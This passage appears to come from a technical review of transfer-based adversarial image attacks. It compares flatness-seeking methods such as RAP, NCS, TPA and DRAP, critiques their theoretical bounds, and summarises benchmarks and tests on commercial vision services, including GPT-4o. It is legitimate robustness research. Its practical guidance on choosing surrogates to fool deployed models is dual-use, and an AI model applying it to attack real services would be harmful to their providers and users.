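1. Starting from x′, take several small steps that lower the loss. The total change e is the reverse perturbation, so called because it undoes some of the attack's progress.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + e.
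3. Return to x′, move it according to the signs of that gradient, and clip it to the budget.

Suppose a narrow peak has height 4 and curvature 20, and a wide one has height 3 and curvature 2. The ordinary attack selects the narrow peak because it is higher. With ρ = 0.5, the lowest nearby loss is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 at the narrow peak and 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 at the wide one, so RAP selects the wide peak.

RAP normally begins with ordinary attack steps and adds the reverse perturbation later. Early on, the image is still near the original photograph, and searching for flatness can slow its progress towards a region of high loss.

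Another attack, PGN, subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of the loss gradient at random points near the image. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, connect the two approaches. Their attack, NCS, maximises

$$\mathbb E[L] - \lambda\,\sigma(L),$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over 20 points near the image. NCS first moves each point a little in a direction likely to make this objective worse, using gradients from earlier steps to avoid extra computation. With a single point and a suitable choice of radii, NCS becomes RAP. If the neighbourhood is small and the points stay where they are, it becomes PGN.

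The connection to PGN follows from a linear approximation. If each pixel value moves at random between −ξ and ξ, the standard deviation of the loss is approximately

$$\sigma(L) \approx \frac{\xi}{\sqrt3}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2.$$

Penalising the spread of the loss in a small neighbourhood is therefore the same as penalising the gradient's length, but in a larger neighbourhood the spread also depends on curvature.

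The attacks optimize for flatness at very different scales. NCS worked best with points up to 32/255 from the adversarial image, twice the perturbation budget, while a later version of RAP changes each pixel value by at most 0.5/255. Noise of up to 32/255 also keeps the attack from depending on exact pixel values, as random image transformations do, so NCS could improve transfer for reasons other than the flatness of the final example.

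### Flat at one point, sharp nearby

The gradient at a single point is a poor measure of flatness, because it is zero at the top of every smooth peak. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, illustrate the difference between slope and curvature with sin(x²). Its first two peaks for positive x are at x ≈ 1.25 and x ≈ 2.80. Both have height 1 and slope 0, but the curvature is about 6.3 at the first and 31.4 at the second. Moving 0.2 to the right of the first peak lowers the function to 0.86, while the same move from the second lowers it to 0.40.

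*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) addresses this kind of failure, in which an adversarial example seems to lie in a flat region but the loss changes sharply nearby. An attack can reduce the risk by penalising large gradients throughout a neighbourhood, because the loss can't change much in a region where the gradient is small everywhere. Averaging over a few random points is weaker. An image can have hundreds of thousands of values, so random points can easily miss the few directions in which the loss falls steeply. RAP searches for the nearby point where the loss is lowest, but it takes only a few gradient steps and can miss that point too.

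### Three terms in the loss gap

Fan and colleagues challenged the belief that flat examples necessarily transfer better. Let $L_F$ be the surrogate's loss, $L_G$ the target's loss and $D = L_G - L_F$ the gap between them. For an image x and a small perturbation δ, their bound is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le{}& \mathbb E\big[D(x)^2 + C\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert_2^2\big]\\ &+ (1+C)\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\nabla L_F(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2\big]\\ &+ 2\,\mathbb E\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial^2 L_F(x+\delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\Big|\Big].\end{aligned}$$

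The first line measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the original images. The second depends on the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example, and the third on its curvature there. The constant C depends on how quickly the probability of an image changes as the attack alters it.

The theorem has five stated assumptions:

- The probability density of natural images has an upper limit.
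- The slope of that density also has an upper limit.
- An adversarial image is no more probable in nature than the original.
- The adversarial example's loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target.
- The surrogate is a ResNet-like network whose layers each apply a linear transformation followed by a ReLU.

Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean the size of the first-order term. An example with a small gradient can still have a large curvature term, so they conclude that flatness alone doesn't determine the bound. Under the broader definition, an example is flat if small moves change the loss little, which requires both a small gradient and low curvature. Their argument is therefore mainly against measuring flatness by the gradient at one point.

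The model-difference term is a more basic limit on what flatness can do. Suppose a sharp surrogate has a bound of 7, made up of 1 for model difference, 4 for slope and 2 for curvature. A perfectly flat surrogate that differs more from the target might have terms of 8, 0 and 0, which give a worse bound of 8. Fan and colleagues treat model difference as constant because they compare attacks on one fixed surrogate. An attacker who retrains the surrogate changes all three terms. Label smoothing, for example, made networks smoother but their gradients less similar to the target's.

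They also suggest that a surrogate only needs to give predictions similar to the target's on natural images, because similar outputs should mean similar gradients. The early ensemble experiments contradict this. The five networks all classified the same photographs well, yet their gradients were almost perpendicular. The lower bound that Zhang and colleagues used for light adversarial training therefore includes gradient similarity as a separate factor.

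### Problems in the proof

The bound also has some technical problems. To derive it, Fan and colleagues expand the squared difference between the target's and surrogate's gradients into the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. They replace the target's gradient, which the attacker can't compute, with the surrogate's gradient and the model-difference term. They then use the dot product to obtain the curvature term.

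The proof also relies on the dot product never being negative, on the grounds that adversarial examples from the surrogate usually have some effect on the target. This isn't one of the five stated assumptions, and it makes the curvature term unnecessary. Leaving out the dot product can then only raise the upper bound, so a bound with just the model-difference and slope terms is still valid, and it is tighter than the published one. The curvature term in the theorem therefore doesn't show that transfer depends on curvature.

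The constant C is doubtful too. The proof defines it as the largest ratio of the original image's probability to the adversarial image's. Under the third assumption, this ratio is at least 1, but the published formula for C never gives a value above 1. Since adversarial images may be far rarer than natural photographs, the correct constant could be very large.

A further inequality converts the bound on the gap into a lower limit on the target's loss. If K is the bound's right-hand side, it states that

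$$L_G^2 \ge \lvert L_F^2 - K\rvert.$$

The inequality doesn't follow from the gap bound. If the surrogate's loss is 3 and the target's is 1, the squared gap is 4, so K can be 4. The inequality would then require the target's squared loss to be at least 9 − 4 = 5, but it is 1. The gap bound implies only that the target's loss is at least 3 − √4 = 1.

Flat examples don't always transfer. In experiments, LGV's individual networks produced flatter examples than the initial network but were generally worse surrogates. Still, the bound isn't evidence that flatness has no effect, because reducing the slope lowers the upper limit on the gap when the other terms are fixed. That limit doesn't determine the actual gap, so flatness could improve transfer on average without guaranteeing it for any particular example.

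Fan and colleagues built on this theory to develop TPA, an attack that also searches for flatness. It maximises the surrogate's loss while penalising the gradient's length at ten random points around the image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, 93.5% of TPA's examples fooled a vision transformer, compared with 62.6% of RAP's. If this result is reliable, it supports searching for flat neighbourhoods, although TPA's random noise also resembles an image transformation.

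### Flat examples and similar surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derive a bound that includes flatness and the difference between surrogates and targets as separate terms. They reverse the sign, so a high risk R means that the attack does badly. Let $\hat R_S$ be the average risk over K surrogates and $R_T$ the expected risk over all possible targets. With high probability,

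$$R_T(x') \le \hat R_S(x') + \Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e)-\hat R_S(x')\Big] + \frac{1}{c_1}D(T\Vert S) + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K.$$

The bracket is the sharpness of the adversarial example in input space. D measures the shift between the surrogate and target distributions, but only on images that fool the surrogates well enough to have an expected risk of at most r. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set a trade-off between the terms, and $\varepsilon_K$ accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

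In the simplest version, risks lie between 0 and 1 and the $c_2 r$ term disappears. D is then the largest difference in average risk between targets and surrogates on any of those images. Suppose the surrogate risk is 0.05, the sharpness is 0.10 and D is 0.60. Ignoring $\varepsilon_K$, the bound is 0.75. Making the example perfectly flat lowers the bound only to 0.65, while halving D lowers it to 0.45.

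In the derivation, sharpness enters when Zheng and colleagues generalise from the K sampled surrogates to other models from the same distribution. The step from that distribution to the targets depends on D, which flattening an example doesn't reduce. The bound therefore gives flat examples an advantage on new models of the same kind, but doesn't guarantee that they will transfer to a target unlike any of the surrogates. The bound of Fan and colleagues also has a separate term for model difference.

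The bound is a guide rather than a way to predict transfer rates, because the attacker doesn't know the target distribution and so can't compute D. The allowance $\varepsilon_K$ also grows with the number of values in the image. For 200 surrogates and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, it is about 15 if ρ equals the perturbation budget, although the risk can't exceed 1. Lowering the allowance to 1 would take about 47,000 surrogates, all drawn independently from one distribution.

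### Removing the search for flatness

To reduce the shift, Zheng and colleagues chose varied surrogates. They started with a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained XCiT. They trained each for 40 more epochs at a fairly high constant learning rate and saved its weights after every epoch, much as LGV does. This gave 200 surrogates. Their attack, DRAP, uses one per step and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each.

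They then removed the search for flatness but kept the same surrogates. The table shows average success rates, in percent, against 31 ImageNet targets at 4/255. "Transformer-like" includes other networks with a similar overall structure. The last row uses one reverse perturbation for all surrogates, as the original RAP does.

| Attack | Ordinary convolutional | Ordinary transformer-like | Adversarially trained convolutional | Adversarially trained transformer-like | All targets |
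|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, five original networks | 55.1 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| DRAP without the search for flatness | 77.7 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| Full DRAP | 80.2 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 46.1 |
| One common reverse perturbation | 77.4 | 47.0 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 43.9 |

Searching for flat examples adds 2.5 points on average. Most of the gain is against ordinary transformer-like targets, with almost none against adversarially trained ones. When Zheng and colleagues combined DRAP with three kinds of image transformation, the search added 1.1 to 2.2 points.

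The enlarged surrogate set seems to matter much more than the flatness search. Without that search, DRAP still beats the momentum attack on the five original networks by 13.5 points. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the momentum attack ran for ten steps and DRAP for 200, but the team used ten because more steps made the momentum attack worse.

The search method also matters. Sharing one reverse perturbation across the surrogates barely improves the average over no search, because an 11-point gain on ordinary transformer-like targets is offset by losses of four to six points on adversarially trained ones. This version also updates the image using all the surrogates together, so the shared perturbation may not be the only cause. The Common Weakness Attack's flatness step averaged 44.9%.

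The experiment fits the theory but doesn't test it fully. The targets belonged to the same four broad groups as the surrogates, which limits the shift between them. Removing the search also shows only the effect of one algorithm, which may change more than flatness. For instance, it may vary the points where the attack computes its gradients.

Zheng and colleagues classify ghost networks, Bayesian sampling and LGV as methods that imitate the range of possible targets rather than flatten the loss. They base this on how the methods work and measure neither effect. Imitating the range of targets is still a plausible alternative explanation for the success of these surrogates, and it is consistent with the large contribution of diversity in LGV.

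### Flatness and transfer across attacks

If flatness largely determined transfer, the attacks that find the flattest examples should have the highest transfer rates. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values instead of their sizes. They concluded that an attack should look for regions where the loss has a high average and a low standard deviation.

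Only the standard deviation measures flatness separately from the height of the loss. A wide peak also raises the average loss, but so does a high one. A correlation between transfer and the two measures together therefore can't show that flatness is responsible. A more convincing test would compare how well examples transfer when they have the same surrogate loss but different sharpness.

In NCS, the standard deviation has very little weight. The stated value of λ is the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so lowering the standard deviation by 1 improves the objective only as much as raising the average loss by 0.0006. A larger λ reduced the success rate against most targets. NCS therefore finds flat regions mainly by maximising the average loss over a wide neighbourhood.

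Qiu and colleagues report that NCS finds flatter maxima than both RAP and PGN. The table gives the transfer success rates, in percent, of these three attacks from Inception-v3 at 16/255. It also includes VNI and EMI, which also use gradients from nearby points but have no explicit flatness objective. Randomised smoothing is a defence that combines predictions for many noisy copies of an image.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Randomised smoothing |
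|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI | 80.9 | 72.0 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| EMI | 82.5 | 74.6 | 33.5 | 71.8 |
| RAP | 74.2 | 73.8 | 16.3 | 71.4 |
| PGN | 90.6 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| NCS | 91.2 | 86.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 |

NCS does best against the first three targets, as expected if flatter examples transfer better. But RAP, which searches explicitly for flatness, does worse than VNI on Inception-v4 and far worse on the adversarially trained network. Against randomised smoothing, the success rates of NCS and PGN are about 12 percentage points lower than those of the other three attacks. NCS also does worse there with a ResNet-50 surrogate, reaching 51.8% compared with 69.9% for EMI. An attack that finds flatter examples can therefore transfer better to some targets and worse to others.

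Results also vary with the experimental setting. TPA had a large advantage in its original experiments, but when Zheng and colleagues tested it on five surrogates at 4/255, it averaged 28.2%, below the momentum attack's 30.1%. PGN averaged 34.5% and RAP 25.4%. SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image and has no flatness objective, reached 45.1%.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical basis for a link between flatness and transfer remains underexplored. The experiments suggest that searching for flat examples often helps, but that the effect depends on the target and on how the attack searches.

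### When the surrogate is perfectly flat

A perfectly flat surrogate gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

A small gap between surrogate and target doesn't prevent this. Suppose both models give the true class a probability of 95% on the original image, so both losses are about 0.05. If the surrogate's loss is constant, the attack never changes the image. The gap stays at zero and the slope and curvature terms in Fan and colleagues' bound vanish, but both models still classify the image correctly, so the attack fails on both.

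This is why TPA has to maximise the surrogate's loss as well as penalise the gradient. Too strong a penalty could keep the image in a flat region where the loss is low. RAP's objective guards against this by maximising the lowest nearby loss, so a flat region with a low loss scores badly.

A surrogate's loss can also look flat only because the network is very confident, as the MNIST networks in the Bayesian experiments were. The logits may still change sharply when the image changes, so the attacker can use their gradient instead, or rescale the loss gradient if the software hasn't rounded it to zero. Rescaling can't help if the logits don't change with the image either.

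An attack therefore needs a slope in the loss to follow away from the original image, and flatness helps only once the loss is high. RAP's late start is consistent with this. When Zheng and colleagues started DRAP's flatness search at the first step instead of later, the average success rate fell from 46.1% to 45.6%.

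## Costs, architectural requirements and independent comparisons

Some methods require only one downloaded network, while others require the training images and enough computing power for a full training run. The table lists the number of gradient computations per attack step, which is 1 for an ordinary attack on one network.

| Approach | Extra training | Cost per attack step | Networks in memory | Training data | Architecture |
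|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of K networks | None with public networks, otherwise up to K full runs | K, or 2K for the Common Weakness Attack | K | Not with public networks | Any |
| Ghost networks | None | 1 | 1 | No | Any for dropout, residual blocks for skip-connection erosion |
| SGM | None | 1 | 1 | No | Skip connections, or parallel branches in the extended version |
| Bayesian sampling | 225 epochs for cSGLD, 10 for fine-tuning a trained network | 1 | 1 at a time | Yes | Any that allows retraining |
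| LGV | 10 epochs | 1 | 1 at a time, with 40 saved | Yes | Any that allows retraining |
| SAM | A full run at twice the usual computation | 1 | 1 | Yes | Any |
| Light adversarial training | A full run with a short attack on every batch | 1 | 1 | Yes | Any |
| Self-distillation | A full run after the teacher's, or one epoch of alignment | 1 | 1 | Images, but not their labels | Any |

An attacker can skip the training if someone has already published a suitable network. Public adversarially trained networks are easy to find, but most were built as defences and trained with larger perturbations than work best against ordinary targets. Storage is rarely a problem. At four bytes per weight, a ResNet-50 takes about 100 megabytes, so LGV's 40 sets of weights need about 4 gigabytes.

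Retraining doesn't work for every network. Fenaux and colleagues had to leave out nine of the 190 models they collected. Some had architectures specialised for inference, which conflicted with LGV's extra training, and the rest caused memory problems with at least one attack.

A special surrogate is trained only once, while an ensemble requires extra computation for every image attacked. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so LGV's ten epochs take about 12.8 million gradient computations. In a ten-step attack, an ensemble of four networks needs 30 more gradient computations per image than a single network. If the four networks are publicly available, the ensemble therefore needs less computation than LGV for up to about 430,000 images, or 7.7 million when compared with a 90-epoch SAM run. Most experiments attack between 1,000 and 5,000 images, where training a special surrogate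 takes more computation than using an ensemble and is justified only by a higher transfer rate.

### How much one method's gain varies

Published gains can't be ranked directly because researchers use different perturbation budgets, attacks, surrogates, targets and other settings. SGM is a good example of this problem because many teams have tested it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They tested SGM with the basic iterative attack and with a much stronger one that combines momentum with four kinds of random change to the image. The table compares their results with three others, with all rates in percent.

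| Study | Surrogate | Target | Budget | Underlying attack | Without SGM | With SGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 16/255 | PGD | 45.0 | 79.9 | 34.9 |
| Gubri and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 4/255 | Basic iterative | 16.6 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 16/255 | Momentum | 57.9 | 73.2 | 15.3 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Nine networks | 8/255 | Basic iterative | 12.2 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
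| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Nine networks | 8/255 | Combined | 64.3 | 68.0 | 3.7 |
| Li and colleagues | EfficientNetV2-M | Nine networks | 8/255 | Combined | 47.0 | 72.2 | 25.2 |

SGM's gain ranges from 4 to 35 points depending on the setup. Within TA-Bench, with the same images and budget, switching to the stronger attack cuts the gain on ResNet-50 from 15 points to 4. With the stronger attack, switching the surrogate to EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network, raises the gain to 25. A reported 20-point gain for another method therefore doesn't show that the method is better than SGM.

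### What changed under equal conditions

TA-Bench uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of its main networks classify correctly. Each of the ten serves as a surrogate against the other nine, and another 15 networks serve only as targets. Every attack runs for 100 steps. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 500 separate images. Each target resizes and crops its input as it normally would. Some earlier experiments skipped this preprocessing, and skipping it makes the targets look slightly more vulnerable. With the basic attack and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average transfer rate was 13.8% without preprocessing and 12.2% with it.

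The table compares surrogate-side methods under both attacks. All the surrogates are ResNet-50s, and the figures are average transfer rates over the other nine networks, in percent.

| Surrogate | Basic iterative attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| SGM | 27.4 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuned Bayesian surrogate | 36.6 | 72.9 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| Adversarially trained (RFA) | 52.5 | 57.0 |

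DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attack pushes images away from the distribution of natural ones. RFA uses the robust surrogates that Springer and colleagues proposed. Both quadruple the basic attack's transfer rate, but with the combined attack they do worse than an unmodified ResNet-50. Random image changes raise the ordinary surrogate's rate by 52 points and RFA's by less than five, so random changes and robust training probably provide much the same benefit. An attacker who can transform the images gains little from this kind of training, at least against these targets.

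The Bayesian surrogate leads by nearly five points with the combined attack. The same team developed both that method and TA-Bench, so the result isn't fully independent.

LGV's 25.2% is well below the 53.5% that Gubri and colleagues measured at half the perturbation budget. A likely reason is that seven of the nine targets are transformers or other recent designs, and only VGG-19 and Inception v3 are older convolutional networks.

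In the benchmark, simple baselines also transferred better than three methods that average many gradients at each step. One of these methods, variance tuning, computes 20 gradients per step on noisy copies of the image, and its baseline used the same noise and the same number of gradients. Li and colleagues conclude that the averaging may matter more than the mechanisms the methods' developers proposed.

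In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticised existing evaluations as unsystematic and sometimes unfair. The later version of the paper, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), tests 23 attacks against 11 defences. It sorts the attacks into five categories, one of which, surrogate refinement, includes SGM, linear backpropagation, robust surrogates and dark surrogate models. It first compares attacks within a category under matching settings, because earlier papers had often compared a new method only with methods of a different kind.

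Their clearest example is DI, a 2019 input transformation that randomly resizes and pads the image. When every method used the same number of copies of the image, DI outperformed all the later methods that had appeared to beat it. Those methods had averaged over several copies while DI used one. The team also found that some momentum attacks get worse with more steps, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps can favour attacks that perform best at that number.

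Attacks with the same per-pixel limit can differ in how visible their changes are. Zhao and colleagues measured visibility in five ways, and nearly all the transfer attacks made changes that were more visible than those of plain PGD at the same limit.

### A benchmark from 2026

Wang and colleagues use a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and combine most surrogate-side methods with the momentum attack. Their overall averages include the surrogate itself and an adversarially trained network that misclassifies about 40% of the images even under the weakest attacks. The table leaves out the surrogate and averages their results separately for ordinary convolutional and transformer targets. All figures are in percent.

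| Method | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | ResNet-50 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Dark surrogate model | Its own trained network | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| LGV | ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 44.6 |
| Model alignment | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned Bayesian surrogate | ResNet-50 | 98.6 | 71.0 |
| AWT | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 74.5 |
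| DRA | ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Blocked attention gradient (PNAPA) | ViT | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Transformer method of Liu and colleagues (2025) | ViT | 84.3 | 85.8 |

Although the benchmark lists four surrogates for all its ensemble attacks, LGV and probably the Bayesian method seem to have used only ResNet-50.

DRA has the highest overall average of any surrogate-side method in the newer benchmark (86.4%), but it came last in TA-Bench with the combined attack. The newer benchmark uses twice the perturbation budget, and its underlying attack uses momentum without image transformations. Either difference could favour a surrogate that already has steady gradients.

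The Bayesian surrogate beats LGV and SGM in both benchmarks and with all three underlying attacks. The ranking between LGV and SGM is less certain, because they are almost level in TA-Bench but LGV is far ahead in the newer results.

The Common Weakness Attack did surprisingly badly against the transformers, fooling them 39.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% for simple averaging over the four surrogates. All four surrogates were ordinary convolutional networks. When Chen and colleagues used only ResNets, the attack's closeness step did not help against transformers either, so the method seems to depend on a more varied ensemble.

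Neither benchmark's main comparison includes a surrogate trained with SAM. AWT is the nearest equivalent, but much of its success may come from gradient averaging. The evidence for SAM comes instead from Gubri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who each found large gains on their own sets of models.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested LGV. With ordinary surrogates and targets, it ranked first of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 98.4%, and fifth on ImageNet, with 63.1%. The four attacks that did better on ImageNet were two based on image transformations, one that searches for flat regions and one that trains a network to generate the noise.

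### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 transfer much better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. In the 2026 benchmark, the momentum attack has a success rate of about 50% on convolutional networks and about 23% on transformers. Surrogate-side methods raise both rates, but most leave a wide gap. With LGV, for instance, the rates are 91% and 45%.

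The gap nearly disappears for methods that start from a ViT. Both such methods in the table do about as well against convolutional networks as against other transformers. However, the convolutional targets in this benchmark are old and small, and they may be easier to fool.

TA-Bench is a better test because it has newer convolutional targets. The table shows the percentage transfer rates for SGM with the combined attack at 8/255.

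| Target | ResNet-50 as surrogate | ViT-B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Inception v3 | 92.1 | 63.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| DeiT-B | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| BEiT-B | 63.2 | 84.4 |
| Swin-B | 52.3 | 76.7 |

Each surrogate has its highest success rate within its own architecture family, but ViT-B's rate drops less outside it. ViT-B averages 67% on five convolutional targets, including ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 averages 55% on four transformers, including ViT-B. Architecture type doesn't fully explain ResNet-50's results, since its success rate is over 20 points lower on ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 than on the two older convolutional networks.

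Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, but that advice depends on the attack. With the basic iterative attack, ViT-B averaged only 9.7% over its nine targets, below ResNet-50's 12.2%. Zhang and colleagues' finding that transformers are often poor surrogates may therefore hold for simple attacks but not for stronger ones.

The transformer's training matters too. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture, but with the combined attack, the self-ensemble of Naseer and colleagues raised the average transfer rate from 63.4% to 81.4% on DeiT-B and from 66.3% to 75.3% on BEiT-B, while lowering it from 67.3% to 64.1% on ViT-B.

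An attacker with only a convolutional network can also close the gap without modifying the network. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled the four transformers 94.8% of the time from an unmodified ResNet-50. OPS did better than any surrogate-side method in the benchmark, but it requires more computation at each step. Its lead may not hold in other settings. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues at 4/255, ordinary ImageNet models had an error rate of 68.0% under OPS and 71.1% under Admix, an older transformation attack that OPS beat by a wide margin in the benchmark.

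### Tests on deployed image services

Attacks on commercial services are harder to evaluate because researchers usually don't know the target's training data, its preprocessing or whether the provider has defended the model. TA-Bench, by contrast, assumes that the attacker has the target's training data, which helps any method that trains a surrogate. A service may also use different labels from ImageNet's, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

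Tests on commercial services have used different criteria for success. In 2016, Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels were close to the target label, while success in the 2024 tests on GPT-4o meant that the chosen object appeared in the model's description. Because the criteria, surrogates and budgets all differed, the much higher success rates on GPT-4o don't show that services have become easier to fool.

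In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of commercial services, Mao and colleagues found that the factors behind a good surrogate interact unpredictably, so an attacker can't expect to find the best surrogate by choosing each factor separately. The study covers only attacks published before 2017, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so it doesn't test SGM, LGV or SAM. Zhao and colleagues include Google Cloud Vision among their own 11 defences.

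The perturbation budget also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 untargeted tests on three commercial services, it determined how a surrogate with heavier adversarial training compared with an ordinary one.

The best surrogate also depends on whether the provider has defended its model. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose between an ordinary and a defended model. For one momentum-based attack on ImageNet, the average error rates were as follows.

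| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An attacker who mistakenly chooses a defended surrogate loses 23 points, compared with six for mistakenly choosing an ordinary one. The ordinary surrogate is therefore the better choice unless the attacker thinks the target is at least 78% likely to be defended. A lightly trained surrogate might do better than either, but the study did not include one.
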